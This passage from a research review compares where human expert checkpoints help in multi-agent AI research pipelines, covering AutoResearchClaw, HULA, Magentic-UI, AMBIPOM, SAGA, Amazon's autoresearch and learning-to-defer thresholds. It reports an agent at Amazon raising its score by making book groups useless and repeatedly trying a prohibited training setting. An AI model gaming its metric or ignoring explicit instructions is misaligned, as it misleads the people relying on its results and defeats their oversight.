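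Thorough had more interventions than CoPilot and did much worse. If Thorough pauses at the last stage of each phase, it shares only one of its eight pauses with CoPilot, the one at the hypothesis stage. The expert would then comment on the experiment after the agents had written the code, and on the paper after they had revised it. This fits the idea that the placement of reviews matters more than their number.

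### What early and late input fixed

Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment each cover half of CoPilot's six points for expert input. According to Liu and colleagues, early input fixes designs that the pipeline can't carry out. On one topic, the agents planned an experiment with 240 combinations of conditions. Early input cut it to a feasible 60 and prescribed suitable statistical tests. But a feasible experiment can still lead to a paper with overstated claims, and early input alone raised mean quality only from 4.03 to 4.28.

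Late expert input corrects a paper's claims by limiting its conclusions to what the experiment measured and disclosing its limitations. Some of the best individual papers came from this mode, but only six of its ten runs finished. An expert who joins at stage 14 can't supply measurements that the experiment failed to produce. Across all seven modes, 11 of the 13 invalid runs stopped at stage 17, where the pipeline blocks drafting if there are no usable results. The causes included missing software, datasets that wouldn't load, and designs too large for the time allowed.

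That explains why late input did not rescue failing runs, but not why Post-Experiment finished fewer runs than Full-Auto, which had no input and finished eight. The two modes are identical through stage 13, so the difference is probably chance. Pre-Experiment also finished eight, so there is no evidence here that early input made completion more likely, even though it is supposed to fix feasibility problems. A difference of two runs between any pair of modes is weak evidence.

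CoPilot, which combines the two halves, had seven accepted papers. That is more than their separate results would predict, but the difference may be due to chance. Each half alone raised the number of accepted papers from two to three. If a paper needs both a sound experiment and honest claims, and each half independently improves one of them, the gains should multiply, giving 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5 accepted papers. Ten runs with a 45% chance of success each would produce seven or more about one time in ten.

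The topic that Liu and colleagues examine most closely shows how the halves depend on each other. The pipeline had to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly holding some data back. In Full-Auto, all eight methods showed exactly zero bias and zero variance. An automatic checker flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The zeros then passed the pipeline's check for invented numbers because the experiment had produced them. The resulting paper reported the experiment's output accurately but was useless, and it scored 4.0.

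In CoPilot, the input required the agents to verify that the methods gave different results, keep the slowest method within the time budget, and claim only what was in the logs. That run compared nine procedures with measurable differences between them, and the paper scored 8.0. Editing at stage 17 could not have turned the first experiment into this one.

### Who wrote the input and who scored the papers

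No expert took part in any of these runs. Liu and colleagues describe the input as "scripted expert interventions" in Appendix E, and they confirm in their ethics discussion that the study had no live human participants. Each mode received the same scripted material at the stages it covered. Liu and colleagues do not identify who wrote the scripts or what that person knew about the topics.

The experiment therefore measures the effect of good advice at a given stage, but not whether an expert would think of that advice. This amounts to assuming a high detection rate in the formula for the value of a checkpoint. For example, the cross-validation guidance warns against almost exactly the failure that occurred in Full-Auto. Someone who had already seen that failure could easily write the guidance, but an expert reading the plan for the first time might not think of it. Scripts can also understate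 what an expert would do, because they can't react to problems their writers didn't foresee.

Liu and colleagues do not give a detailed account of how the full papers were graded, but they label the 4.0 and 8.0 as stage-20 scores, which suggests that the grades came from the pipeline's own quality gate. For a separate test of the experiment stage, they describe a strict procedure in which two AI agents grade the work independently against a rubric and human experts grade a subset.

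If so, the scores are hard to interpret, because Gate-Only, CoPilot, Step-by-Step and Post-Experiment all receive expert input at stage 20, and these four modes have the highest mean scores. Late input may have made the papers better, or input at the gate may have raised the grade directly. The published results can't separate these explanations.

The benefit was much smaller in the test with the stricter graders. On 25 topics, CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596, an improvement of about 9%, compared with 80% for mean paper quality. Most of the gain was in the analysis of results (0.523 against 0.442), while scores for the code and its execution changed little. Some of the shortfall is expected because this test stops before the paper is written, so it doesn't measure whatever input at the drafting stage adds.

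Another of their tests indicates how much a single run depends on luck. Liu and colleagues ran Full-Auto three times on each of the ten topics and kept the best-scoring paper. Mean quality was 5.62, higher than in any single-run mode except CoPilot, and all ten topics produced a paper, though only three passed. They warn against comparing these figures with the single-run results. Picking the highest of three scores will raise the average even if the papers are no better. Still, a run costs $3 to $15 in model usage, so an operator considering expert review should also consider paying for two more runs.

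### Why approval at every stage did worse than six interventions

Step-by-Step covers every stage that CoPilot covers, so its lower score is odd. Liu and colleagues explain that approvals at unimportant stages "add noise without information", but it is hard to see how an approval that leaves the work unchanged could do harm. If Step-by-Step got the same advice as CoPilot at the six shared stages, the two should have scored about the same.

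More likely, Step-by-Step didn't get the same advice as CoPilot. Liu and colleagues describe Step-by-Step's interventions as mostly approvals, and say that CoPilot received the most targeted ones. In that case, the comparison is between giving advice and giving approval, and the number of pauses matters little. Step-by-Step also scored almost the same as Gate-Only (5.19 and 5.03, with five accepted papers each), as one would expect if twenty additional approvals had no effect.

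Liu and colleagues' audit of 20 finished papers from Full-Auto and Step-by-Step supports the same conclusion. The abstract came before the title command in all 20, an image caption had become a section heading in 17, and the same figure appeared twice in 16. Anyone who had looked at the output would have noticed, yet the Step-by-Step papers had such faults despite a scripted approval at every stage.

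Fatigue can't explain the low score, because a script played the expert's part. A live expert facing 23 requests might well do worse.

The number of interventions is itself uncertain. Liu and colleagues list 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step in their results table, but 19 and 29 in the text that discusses it. CoPilot also allows additional pauses when the system is uncertain, and a run that returns to an earlier stage could trigger the same pause twice, so the larger numbers may count events that the table leaves out. They don't reconcile the two. On the table's figures CoPilot needed about a quarter as many interventions as Step-by-Step, and on the text's figures about two thirds, which makes it much less of a bargain. (The text also calls Gate-Only the only mode in which all ten runs were valid, although Step-by-Step matched it.)

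The software that people install differs from what Liu and colleagues tested. AutoResearchClaw's *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide* lists pauses in co-pilot mode at more than a dozen stages, but not at stage 14, one of the six in the experiment. At a pause, the user can approve, reject, edit the files, discuss the work with the model, add guidance for later stages, or skip the stage. At stage 8, a user might pick one of three hypotheses, narrow it, and name the methods it has to beat. This is much more input than approval or rejection, and closer to what the scripts in CoPilot apparently supplied.

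### Checkpoints in health technology assessment

Health technology assessment means judging whether a treatment is worth paying for, based on evidence about its benefits and costs. At ISPOR Europe 2026, a health economics conference, Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues presented *Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?*, which reports on the placement of checkpoints in an AI-assisted workflow that prepares such evidence.

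Experts reviewed 100 intermediate outputs from ten cancer-drug scenarios. The outputs came from framing the question, extracting evidence, choosing comparison treatments and outcomes, checking citations, and finally reviewing what was material. The experts found 60 outputs correct and 40 wrong. Of the errors, 14 were material, 21 moderate and 5 minor.

Dhaundiyal and colleagues then calculated how many errors would remain under four strategies. They decided in advance which checkpoint could reasonably catch each type of error and counted every such error as caught, rather than observing what reviewers caught. The last two columns below show the results if reviewers instead find three quarters of the errors assigned to them, with one chance at each error. That rate is invented for illustration, although it is close to what Singh and Pawar's program achieved after the researcher stage.

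| Strategy | Errors left, as reported | Material errors left, as reported | Errors left at 75% detection | Material errors left at 75% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 14 | 40 | 14 |
| Final review only | 24 | 1 | 28 | 4.3 |
| One review at the midpoint | 14 | 0 | 20.5 | 3.5 |
| Review at each decision-critical step | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.5 |

The zero in the bottom row follows from the assumptions that every error has a checkpoint assigned to it and that reviewers never miss an error. The ranking of the strategies is more reliable because it depends on which errors a reviewer could see at each point, but that is also the researchers' judgment.

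Even if the assumptions hold, the case for several checkpoints depends on how much the smaller errors matter. Final review removes 13 of the 14 material errors (those that could change a funding decision) but only 3 of the other 26. Moving the review to the midpoint removes one more material error, which is very little gain for a company that cares only about those, but a company that must defend every citation gains a lot from the move.

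The study also treats the 100 outputs as separate items, so it does not track how an error such as a wrong comparison treatment spreads from the framing of the question to the evidence and conclusions. Preventing that spread is the main reason to check early. Dhaundiyal and colleagues, who all work at the research and analytics company Evalueserve, call the study exploratory and want future work to use two independent assessors and measure real review times.

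Experts found errors in 40 of 100 outputs from a real workflow. This may be the most useful number because the workflow produced the errors itself, whereas Singh and Pawar had to plant theirs.

### Two decision gates in economic research

*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a pipeline for empirical economics that involves a researcher only twice. The agents first examine a dataset and propose research questions they could answer with it. The researcher picks one or asks for a new set. The agents then run the statistical analysis, write the paper, and review and revise it, usually two or three times. At the end, the researcher decides whether the paper is good enough to publish.

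Twelve of 14 runs finished with no other human help. The other two stopped when a statistical model failed to converge. A run cost $0.80 to $1.50 in model usage and took 20 to 25 minutes, so even with only two gates, the time spent waiting for the researcher could easily exceed the agents' working time.

In the main result, 87% of the agents' questions (69 of 79) were feasible when the agents examined the dataset before proposing them, compared with 41% (34 of 82) when they knew only its name and general subject. Two researchers judged feasibility, but the improvement came from the information given to the agents, not from human input. The better information also left the researcher at the first gate with fewer impossible questions to weed out.

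Zhu and Wang did not run the pipeline without its gates, and they don't report how often the researcher overruled the system's ranking or refused to publish. In their one detailed example, about education and the gender gap in occupations among rural Chinese women, the researcher chose the question the system had ranked first, so the pipeline would presumably have written the same paper if it had chosen the top-ranked question itself.

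There is also no gate at the analysis plan, where the example seems to have needed one most. The reviewer agent gave the first draft 3.2 out of 10 for the credibility of its causal claims because causation might run in the opposite direction. An economist who saw the plan could have raised this problem before any model ran. Further analysis by the agents lifted the score to 5.8. Across the 12 finished runs, the average overall score rose from 4.8 to 6.3, but the same language model wrote and graded the papers, a circularity that Zhu and Wang acknowledge.

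A gate at the end can also add many flukes to the literature, as Zhu and Wang themselves warn, if a researcher runs the pipeline on many questions and publishes only the papers with significant results. The pipeline records every question it proposed, so others can see how many there were, but the researcher can still leave them unreported.

### A checkpoint at every stage boundary at Meta

Engineers at Meta improve the models that rank advertisements by trying new techniques one at a time, and one attempt can take several weeks. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara et al., 2026) describes an agent that now does much of this work. It is a single agent, not a multi-agent pipeline, but it works in stages, and an engineer reviews the work at each stage boundary.

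| After the agent has | The engineer |
|---|---|
| Proposed hypotheses | Approves one or substitutes another |
| Planned the experiments | Confirms the set of experiments and the computing budget |
| Run the experiments | Confirms the results and the statistics |
| Written a proposal | Revises it and sends it to the normal review |

In the first two reviews, experts guide the work as well as judge it. Both reviews come before training, when changing course wastes almost no effort. Once large training jobs have started, a bad hypothesis has already used computing time, so the rework term in the earlier formula jumps between the second checkpoint and the third.

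Gao and colleagues report that the system completed "multiple times" as many attempts per engineer-week as engineers working by hand, and that its proposals passed review at a much higher rate, but they give no figures for either. Their most specific result is a 2.56% reduction in prediction error on one experimental model. They didn't compare the system with and without its checkpoints, so these results don't show what the reviews contribute.

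The reviews are partly meant to stop invented code before training starts and faulty evaluations before they become proposals. But Gao and colleagues name automatic remedies for the five failures they saw repeatedly. Tests before launch catch calls to functions that do not exist, and automatically repeating noisy experiments reduces claims based on a single lucky run. The engineers may have caught many other mistakes, but there is no count of them.

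### Experiments with live people

The comparisons so far rely on scripts or assumptions, or lack a comparison group. Two experiments put live people into different parts of a process, but neither group consisted of subject experts.

In *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building*, Daull, Bellot and colleagues (2025) recruited ten young data scientists, only one of whom had expertise in language models. The participants guided four agents that write small programs for generating long scientific documents. One agent decides which program to build next, another codes it, a third evaluates the result and a fourth files the program for reuse. Participants could step in before or after any agent's turn. The score measures how closely a generated document resembles a real one on the same subject.

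| Minutes with human guidance | Minutes of automatic work | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| 60 | 0 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| 50 | 10 | 46.9 | 59.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 42.3 | 54.9 |

Guidance followed by automation worked better than either full guidance or none. This result concerns when people stop helping, and it fits the claim that human input is most valuable early on. Full guidance did slightly worse than none, perhaps because people are slow and the agents got fewer attempts. The participants spent 80% of their time on the coding agent and 15% on the agent that chooses what to build. They often contributed basic information about the working environment, such as which databases were available or where to find a password.

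Each condition had only three runs, so one very good run can raise the average a lot. If the mean and best scores describe the same three runs, the other two runs in the 30-and-30 condition averaged about 36, no better than full automation. The other two in the 50-and-10 condition averaged about 41, still better than full automation. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are far behind current models, and newer agents might need less guidance.

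*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) separately varied how involved its 248 participants were in planning and in execution. An agent wrote a plan for an everyday task, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, then carried it out in a simulation. Involvement could help at both steps, by repairing a poor plan or correcting an error during execution, but on some tasks people made the plan worse. Taking part was also mentally demanding and left them less confident in their decisions. It did not teach them when to trust the agent, possibly because a wrong plan can look reasonable.

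Early input is especially risky because a person's mistakes can affect all the later steps. Daull and colleagues saw errors from mistaken feedback at the start of a session compound in later work, and concluded that their system needed a way to delete such feedback from the agents' memory. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026) reports that when teams of agents made diagnoses, correct interventions at the points where the reasoning was liable to fail improved accuracy and stability, while wrong or biased ones at those points increased the agents' uncertainty and disagreement and led them further from the correct diagnosis.

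## Expert guidance on plans and on the direction of work

Unlike validation, guidance can change the goal, the constraints or the method before the agents start work. But it cannot catch the researcher agent copying the wrong number from the filing, because the agent hasn't produced a number yet.

In the checkpoint formula, guidance lowers *p*, the chance of an error, whereas a check catches a share *d* of the errors that have already happened. Suppose the accountant's advice lowers *p* from 0.4 to 0.3 in the earlier example, where an error that ships costs 100. With no later check, the advice is worth 10, minus the cost of her time. If a check after the researcher catches 75% of errors and each repair costs 5, the average error costs 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 100 = 28.75, and the same advice is worth only about 2.9. But advice that keeps the report from answering the wrong question is still worth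 10, because no check on figures would reveal that error. Guidance is therefore most valuable against errors that later checks would miss.

### Editing a plan before it runs

Many pipelines start by writing a plan, which lets an expert see what the agents are about to do. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how people revise such plans, using a prototype called AMBIPOM that draws the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for one of four agents (search, math, code or common sense), and each arrow carries a result from one subtask to another. The researchers describe every revision by its mode, scope and level.

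| Axis | Options |
|---|---|
| Mode | Structural: the user edits the graph directly. Semantic: the user writes feedback, and a language model revises the plan |
| Scope | Global: the revision can affect the entire plan. Targeted: it can affect only the steps the user selects |
| Level | Low: add, change or delete a single step or arrow. High: merge several steps into one, or split one into several |

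Thirteen people from an industry research lab each worked on eight questions whose starting plans could contain errors. For half of the questions they had all of AMBIPOM's tools, and for the other half only global feedback and low-level edits. The plans were slightly better with the basic set, although He and colleagues had expected the full set to produce better ones. The extra tools made the work easier, since automatic merging and splitting took less mental effort than editing by hand, and targeted feedback needed fewer messages.

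Participants usually made broad changes in writing and then fixed details by hand. In 169 of their 178 written messages, they told the model what to do, such as split a step. In only nine did they describe a problem and leave the remedy to the model. They saw feedback on the whole plan as easy but risky, because the model might break parts that were fine. As the sessions went on, they trusted the automatic edits more and checked results less. The questions were general, so the study is better evidence about the tools than about what a specialist would contribute.

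### One plan, two kinds of revision

An invented example shows how global and targeted feedback differ. The question is whether Boeing's or Airbus's revenue grew by more dollars last year, and the agents propose this plan:

1. Search for Boeing's revenue in both years.
2. Search for Airbus's revenue in both years.
3. Compute Boeing's increase from the results of step 1.
4. Compute Airbus's increase from the results of step 2.
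5. Say which increase is larger.

The accountant knows that Airbus reports in euros, so she sees that step 5 would compare dollars with euros. With global feedback, she asks for a conversion at each year's average exchange rate, and the model rewrites the whole plan, adding a search for the exchange rates and a conversion before step 4. It might change another step by accident, for example by narrowing Boeing's revenue to commercial aircraft, so the accountant has to reread the whole plan.

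With targeted feedback, she selects step 4 and asks for the same conversion. The model receives only that step, its input values and its output value. It can replace step 4 with a search, a conversion and a subtraction, leaving the other four steps unchanged. But the result must keep its old name, because if the model renames "airbus_increase" to "airbus_increase_usd", step 5 no longer gets its input and the revision fails.

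Suppose she decides that growth should be a percentage. Global feedback can change steps 3, 4 and 5 together. If she selects only step 4, the new plan will compare a percentage for Airbus with a dollar amount for Boeing. She could select all three steps, but she would have to work out for herself which steps the change affects.

He and colleagues measured this tradeoff on a benchmark. They damaged 200 correct plans in various ways to get 1,150 faulty ones, and gave a model a written instruction for each repair. For the math questions, they also ran the repaired plans to check whether the final answer was right.

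| Result | Global feedback | Targeted feedback | Targeted, with the full plan visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plans, out of 1,150 | 1,150 | 1,122 | 1,134 |
| Steps outside the target left unchanged | 97.3% to 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right answers on math questions | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| Right answers when a step was missing | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
| Right answers when a step's description was wrong | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |

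Global feedback was the most robust because adding a step usually means changing the steps around it, and only a model that can rewrite the whole plan can do that. Targeted feedback kept the structure stable because the software prevented the model from changing anything else, which works well when the error is inside one step. But the gain in stability was small, since even global feedback left an average of at least 97.3% of the other steps unchanged for every type of repair.

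Part of the accuracy gap may come from wording. The instructions for global feedback identified steps by number, while those for targeted feedback referred only to the selected region. The instructions also always described the correct repair, so the benchmark tests whether a model can carry out good advice. In practice, the accountant first has to notice that the euros are a problem.

He and colleagues also had the model write a list of individual edits instead of a new plan. A person can audit such a list, but only 197 of 250 lists were valid, because a mistake in one edit could invalidate the next. They recommend that software preview each change and warn about missing inputs. They published the work in May 2026 and left larger tests on naturally occurring faulty plans for future work.

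### What a simulated user added in Magentic-UI

AMBIPOM builds on earlier systems that show the user a plan as a simple list. One of these, Magentic-UI, is a Microsoft prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its orchestrator first asks a question if the request is unclear, then proposes steps that the user can edit, and starts only when the user accepts them (Mozannar, Bansal et al., 2025). A user who knows that only the manufacturer's website sells a certain charger, for instance, can edit the plan accordingly. The user can also take over the browser during the run. The orchestrator can ask for help, but only after the other agents have failed.

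Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, using a language model to simulate the user. They tried two simulated users, one that ran on a stronger model than the agents and one that ran on the same model as the agents but had notes on each question, including a plan written by a person.

| Condition | Right answers | Questions on which the agents asked for help |
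|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | None |
| User with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| User with notes on the question | 51.9% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues take this as evidence that light human feedback can help a lot. But the agents' requests for help can account for less than half of the improvement. The user with notes raised the number of right answers by about 35, but the agents asked for help on only about 16 questions. The user with a stronger model raised it by about 20, and the agents asked for help on about 7. The rest of the improvement must have come from feedback on the plans, from answers the simulated user supplied, or from chance.

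Much of the gain could come from answers that the simulated user supplied when the agents gave no final answer. The user with notes did this on 18% of questions (about 29), and Mozannar and colleagues don't report how many of those answers were right. Feedback on plans also takes a person's time, which the low rate of requests doesn't measure. The simulated users stand in for experts, but few real experts start with a written solution to the problem.

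In a separate study, 12 people used the system for tasks such as ordering a pizza. They often edited the plan before the run, mostly to add preferences, and many also tried to change it during the run, with mixed success. Several asked for an option to change the plan at the point where they could only approve or reject an action. AMBIPOM gives users more control by replacing the list with a graph that they can edit and run step by step.

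### Approved plans and discarded code at Atlassian

HULA, an internal tool at the software company Atlassian, provides the best evidence of what happens after an expert approves a plan. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports on its use on 663 real tasks over two months. One agent finds the relevant files and plans the changes, and another writes the code. The engineer can edit the plan, add instructions or ask for a new one, and later do the same with the code. A satisfied engineer then opens a pull request, asking colleagues to review the code and merge it into the product.

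| Step | Tasks | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer starts HULA | 663 | |
| HULA produces a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approves the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produces code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opens a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Colleagues merge it | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved four fifths of the plans but took only a quarter of the resulting code further. Overall, 8% of the tasks ended in merged code. Engineers may have dropped out for various reasons, and some may have copied useful parts of the code by hand. Still, approval of a plan was a poor predictor of whether its code would be good enough.

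The survey of 109 users suggests that some problems were already present in the plans. Only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the task description, although engineers had approved 82% of plans. The first figure is a share of users and the second a share of tasks, but an engineer may well approve a mediocre plan just to see the resulting code. Other problems appeared only in the code, which 25 respondents said behaved incorrectly. Fourteen had difficulty returning to an earlier stage, and others asked for an easier way to move between planning and coding.

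Guidance also depended on what people wrote before HULA started. In a test without human feedback, the planning agent found 86% of the files that needed changes on a public benchmark but only 30% on Atlassian's own tasks. The typical benchmark description was about four times as long as Atlassian's, whose teams often settle details in meetings and chats that agents have no access to. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also note that Atlassian's tasks covered more programming languages, so short descriptions may not be the main cause of the gap.

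Atlassian kept using HULA, and its *Introducing HULA* reports about 900 merged pull requests in total but not how many tasks engineers tried. In a follow-up paper, Pasuksmit, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues evaluated the quality of the generated code with functional tests and a model's similarity ratings. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a later system for coding agents that, like HULA, works inside the tools a team already uses, but it concentrates human effort at a few gates where decisions have serious consequences.

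### Redirection during long runs

A plan for a few web searches can last until the task is done, but a research project that runs for weeks is likely to need a new plan before it ends. An expert may then help by suggesting a different approach.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on twelve weeks of such work at Amazon. An agent repeatedly changed the training of a book recommendation model, ran an experiment and kept changes that raised a score. The team used this method in two separate systems, for a total of more than 220 experiments. The team concludes that the agents improved results within an approach, but a new approach had to come from outside.

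In the first system, where one experiment took 9 to 19 hours, a second language model acted as critic. It suggested a different direction, in a few sentences, only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments. After the agent had spent five experiments combining compressed data about books, the critic identified the data, not the model, as the problem and suggested describing each book by the books that customers bought with it. The system's top six recommendations had included 5.48% of test purchases. That share rose to 5.98% within three experiments, and later to 6.90%.

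In the second system, where an experiment took under an hour, a person set a new direction between runs. The score measures how similar the books in each group are.

| Phase | Source of the direction | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tuned by hand | Engineers | 0.348 |
| 1. Search for a better architecture | Agent | 0.691 |
| 2. More data and a second goal, purity of genre | Person | 0.692 |
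| 3. Data on book content only | Person | 0.633 |
| 4. Data on content and customer behavior | Person | 0.735 |

The agent's own search accounts for most of the improvement. The person's three changes of direction added 0.044 to the score overall. One of them lowered it, though Chandran and colleagues say that this failure led to the approach in phase 4. The phases used different data and goals, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

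The first system weakens the case for a human expert in this role, since a language model supplied the new direction there. It also contains a counterexample to the general claim. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed that 83% of books had no purchase data and so never appeared in recommendations. Without direction, it built a way to place them using their text. The team didn't run the same project with and without the critic, so the agent might eventually have found the better data by itself.

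People also questioned the goal, which neither agent did. In the second system, the agent found that it could raise the score by splitting books into ever smaller groups, which made the groups useless, so the team had to add limits and another measure. After more than 150 experiments, no run had met all three of the team's criteria, and a person decided to solve that part of the problem outside the model.

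Guidance also needs to be enforced. The second system's instructions prohibited training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) because that had already failed, but the agent still tried it at least six times.

### SAGA's three levels of involvement

Agents can also take over some of the questioning of goals. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, present SAGA, which designs molecules and materials and revises its own objectives between rounds. A planner proposes objectives, an implementer turns them into scoring programs, an optimizer searches for candidates with high scores, and an analyzer looks for weaknesses in the results. Scientists can take part at three levels:

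- In co-pilot mode, they review and revise both the analysis and the new objectives.
- In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the analysis.
- In autopilot mode, they take no part after the start.

Autopilot often did about as well as the modes that involved people. On superhard materials, it was comparable on all five measures. On DNA sequences that switch on genes in liver cells, it matched the other modes on specificity and did better on diversity and stability. On chemical processes, individual measures varied more when people were less involved.

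Even in autopilot mode, scientists write the overall goal, the background and usually some starting objectives. The comparison therefore suggests only that further advice added little once SAGA had that guidance. The three modes were also compared on computed predictions, not in the laboratory tests, in which three of 24 designed nanobodies (small antibodies) bound their target.

In SAGA's semi-pilot mode, scientists can give advice between rounds based on results that did not exist when the project began. After the first round of nanobody design, for example, they saw that one region of the molecules had low predicted stability and asked SAGA to improve it. SAGA then gave stability more weight and allowed a different shape in that region.

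### Problems that appear only in execution

The case for placing experts at the plan is that changes are cheapest there. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how much such early direction helps, and how detailed it has to be. At Meta, they had an agent build benchmarks for other research agents over ten rounds of revision. A lower score for the agents that attempt the benchmark means a harder and more useful one, as long as it is valid, which a language model checked. These are the results for a benchmark on whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms:

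| Human direction before the run | Score of Muse Spark, the model that built it | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent picked its own subject) | 90 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and selected sources | 43.5 | 65.9 |

Detailed direction made a large difference, while one sentence of direction did little for Muse Spark. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, replacing the one sentence with a detailed specification lowered Claude Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4. Each condition was run once, and the specification came with selected sources, so it is unclear whether the instructions or the sources mattered more.

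A third benchmark, on repairing faulty training code, shows the limits of early direction. It too began with a detailed specification, but after five rounds Muse Spark still scored above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run into two branches. In one, a person told the agent to use jobs that take several hours, complete files instead of excerpts, and tests of how the code behaves. Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2 in that branch and 88.1 in the other. A model that had played no part in building the benchmark scored 48.8 and 83.8, respectively. The three instructions didn't change what the benchmark measured, and an expert could have written them at the start. But the specification evidently didn't include them, and the omission became clear after five rounds of easy tasks.

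Other evidence also counts against limiting expert input to the plan. Early input alone barely raised the quality of papers in the AutoResearchClaw experiment, and three quarters of the code from approved HULA plans was taken no further. One Magentic-UI participant found that the agent, when looking up aquarium prices, had assumed the participant lived outside Washington State. A plan to compare ticket prices would not have shown this problem, because the question of residence came up only on the aquarium's website.

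The tool-building study by Daull and colleagues fits this pattern. People spent most of their time on the coding stage, often supplying facts about the working environment, and little on deciding what to build. These times may understate the value of guidance on what to build, since one sentence of it may save an hour of coding. Once the agents had the facts about their environment, they needed much less help with coding, and people's share of the time at that stage fell from about 60% in the first iteration to about 5% in later ones.

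Some of those facts could have gone into the plan if anyone had known the agents would need them. When Daull and colleagues applied their system to marine pollution, they gave the coding agent its data sources and passwords in advance, and the first tests still failed because access codes and web addresses were missing.

An expert can therefore settle the goal, the known constraints and the choice of sources before the run, but will probably need to see some results before advising on the rest. Where a trial is quick and does no harm, the pipeline can run a small case before the expert reviews the full plan. Three of the 13 AMBIPOM participants worked roughly this way, running a plan early and using its failures to decide what to change. This would have been a poor choice in Amazon's first system, where a failed experiment could waste most of a day.

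## Letting agents decide when to ask an expert

A checkpoint stops every run, even when nothing has gone wrong. An agent that could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong could stop only for those. It would need a rule for when to ask an expert, which is easy to derive, and a good estimate of its own accuracy, which is much harder to get.

### The threshold for asking

Suppose an agent has an answer and a probability *p* that the answer is right. (In the checkpoint formula, *p* was the chance of an error.) A wrong answer costs *W*, a question to the expert costs *C*, and the expert is always right. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and asking costs *C*. Asking is cheaper when *C* < (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives the rule:

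**ask when p < 1 − C/W**

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should ask an expert whenever it is less than 75% sure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the agent's probabilities are accurate. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points in effect uses a threshold of 65%, and acts on answers it should have sent to the expert. The expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the agent overestimates or underestimates its accuracy.

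Experts also make mistakes. If the expert is right with probability *a*, asking costs *C* + (1 − *a*)*W*, and the rule becomes:

**ask when p < a − C/W**

If the expert is right 90% of the time, the threshold for asking falls from 75% to 65%. Asking raises the chance of a right answer by *a* − *p*, and that gain has to be worth more than the expert's time. An agent that is 70% sure shouldn't ask this expert, because the 20-point gain in accuracy is worth 0.2*W* and the expert's time is worth 0.25*W*.

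| Cost of an error, in reviews | Threshold if the expert is always right | Threshold if the expert is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 75% | 65% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 25 | 96% | 86% |

The last row matches the invented costs for the financial pipeline, 100 for an error and 4 for a review. With those values, the agent would ask about almost everything unless it was very accurate and its confidence reflected that. The rule also treats *C* as fixed, although *C* rises when other questions are already waiting for the same expert.

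Researchers call training a system to make this choice *learning to defer*. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version that can have several experts with different fees, where a router sends each case to the expert with the lowest expected error cost plus fee. If the agent counts as an expert with no fee and there is one human, this rule is the threshold above. The paper then lets the router also choose what information the expert receives. A document may correct one expert's mistake and add little for another, so an expert who would be a poor choice without the document can be the best choice with it. In the financial pipeline, the router would decide together whether to ask the accountant and whether to fetch the relevant page of the filing for her.

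### Deferring, clarifying and abstaining

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with experiments, distinguish two ways an agent can escalate: deferral, in which it hands the decision to someone else, and clarification, in which it asks for missing information and keeps control. An agent can also abstain by giving no answer, and then nobody has to take over. Suppose the researcher agent finds an original and a restated figure for Boeing's costs. It could let the accountant choose between them (deferral), ask whether the client wants restated figures (clarification), or leave the cost ratio out of the report (abstention).

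The rule for abstention goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work. The system answers only if its confidence is at least 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty for not answering divided by the penalty for an error. Whether to defer also depends on how well the expert would do, so the case the agent is least sure about may be a poor one to hand over if the expert would probably get it wrong too. A clarifying question is worth asking if the answer is likely to narrow down what the user wants enough to justify the interruption. The best question may not be about the point the agent is least sure of, because the user may not be able to settle it.

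Timing also matters in a task with many steps. Lin and colleagues note that deferring to an expert can recover the most before an irreversible action and may recover less as side effects build up. For example, an accountant can do little about a wrong figure after the report has gone to clients. But an agent that waits another step may find it doesn't need help, so it has to weigh what it might learn by waiting against the options it might lose.

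### How readily eight models escalate

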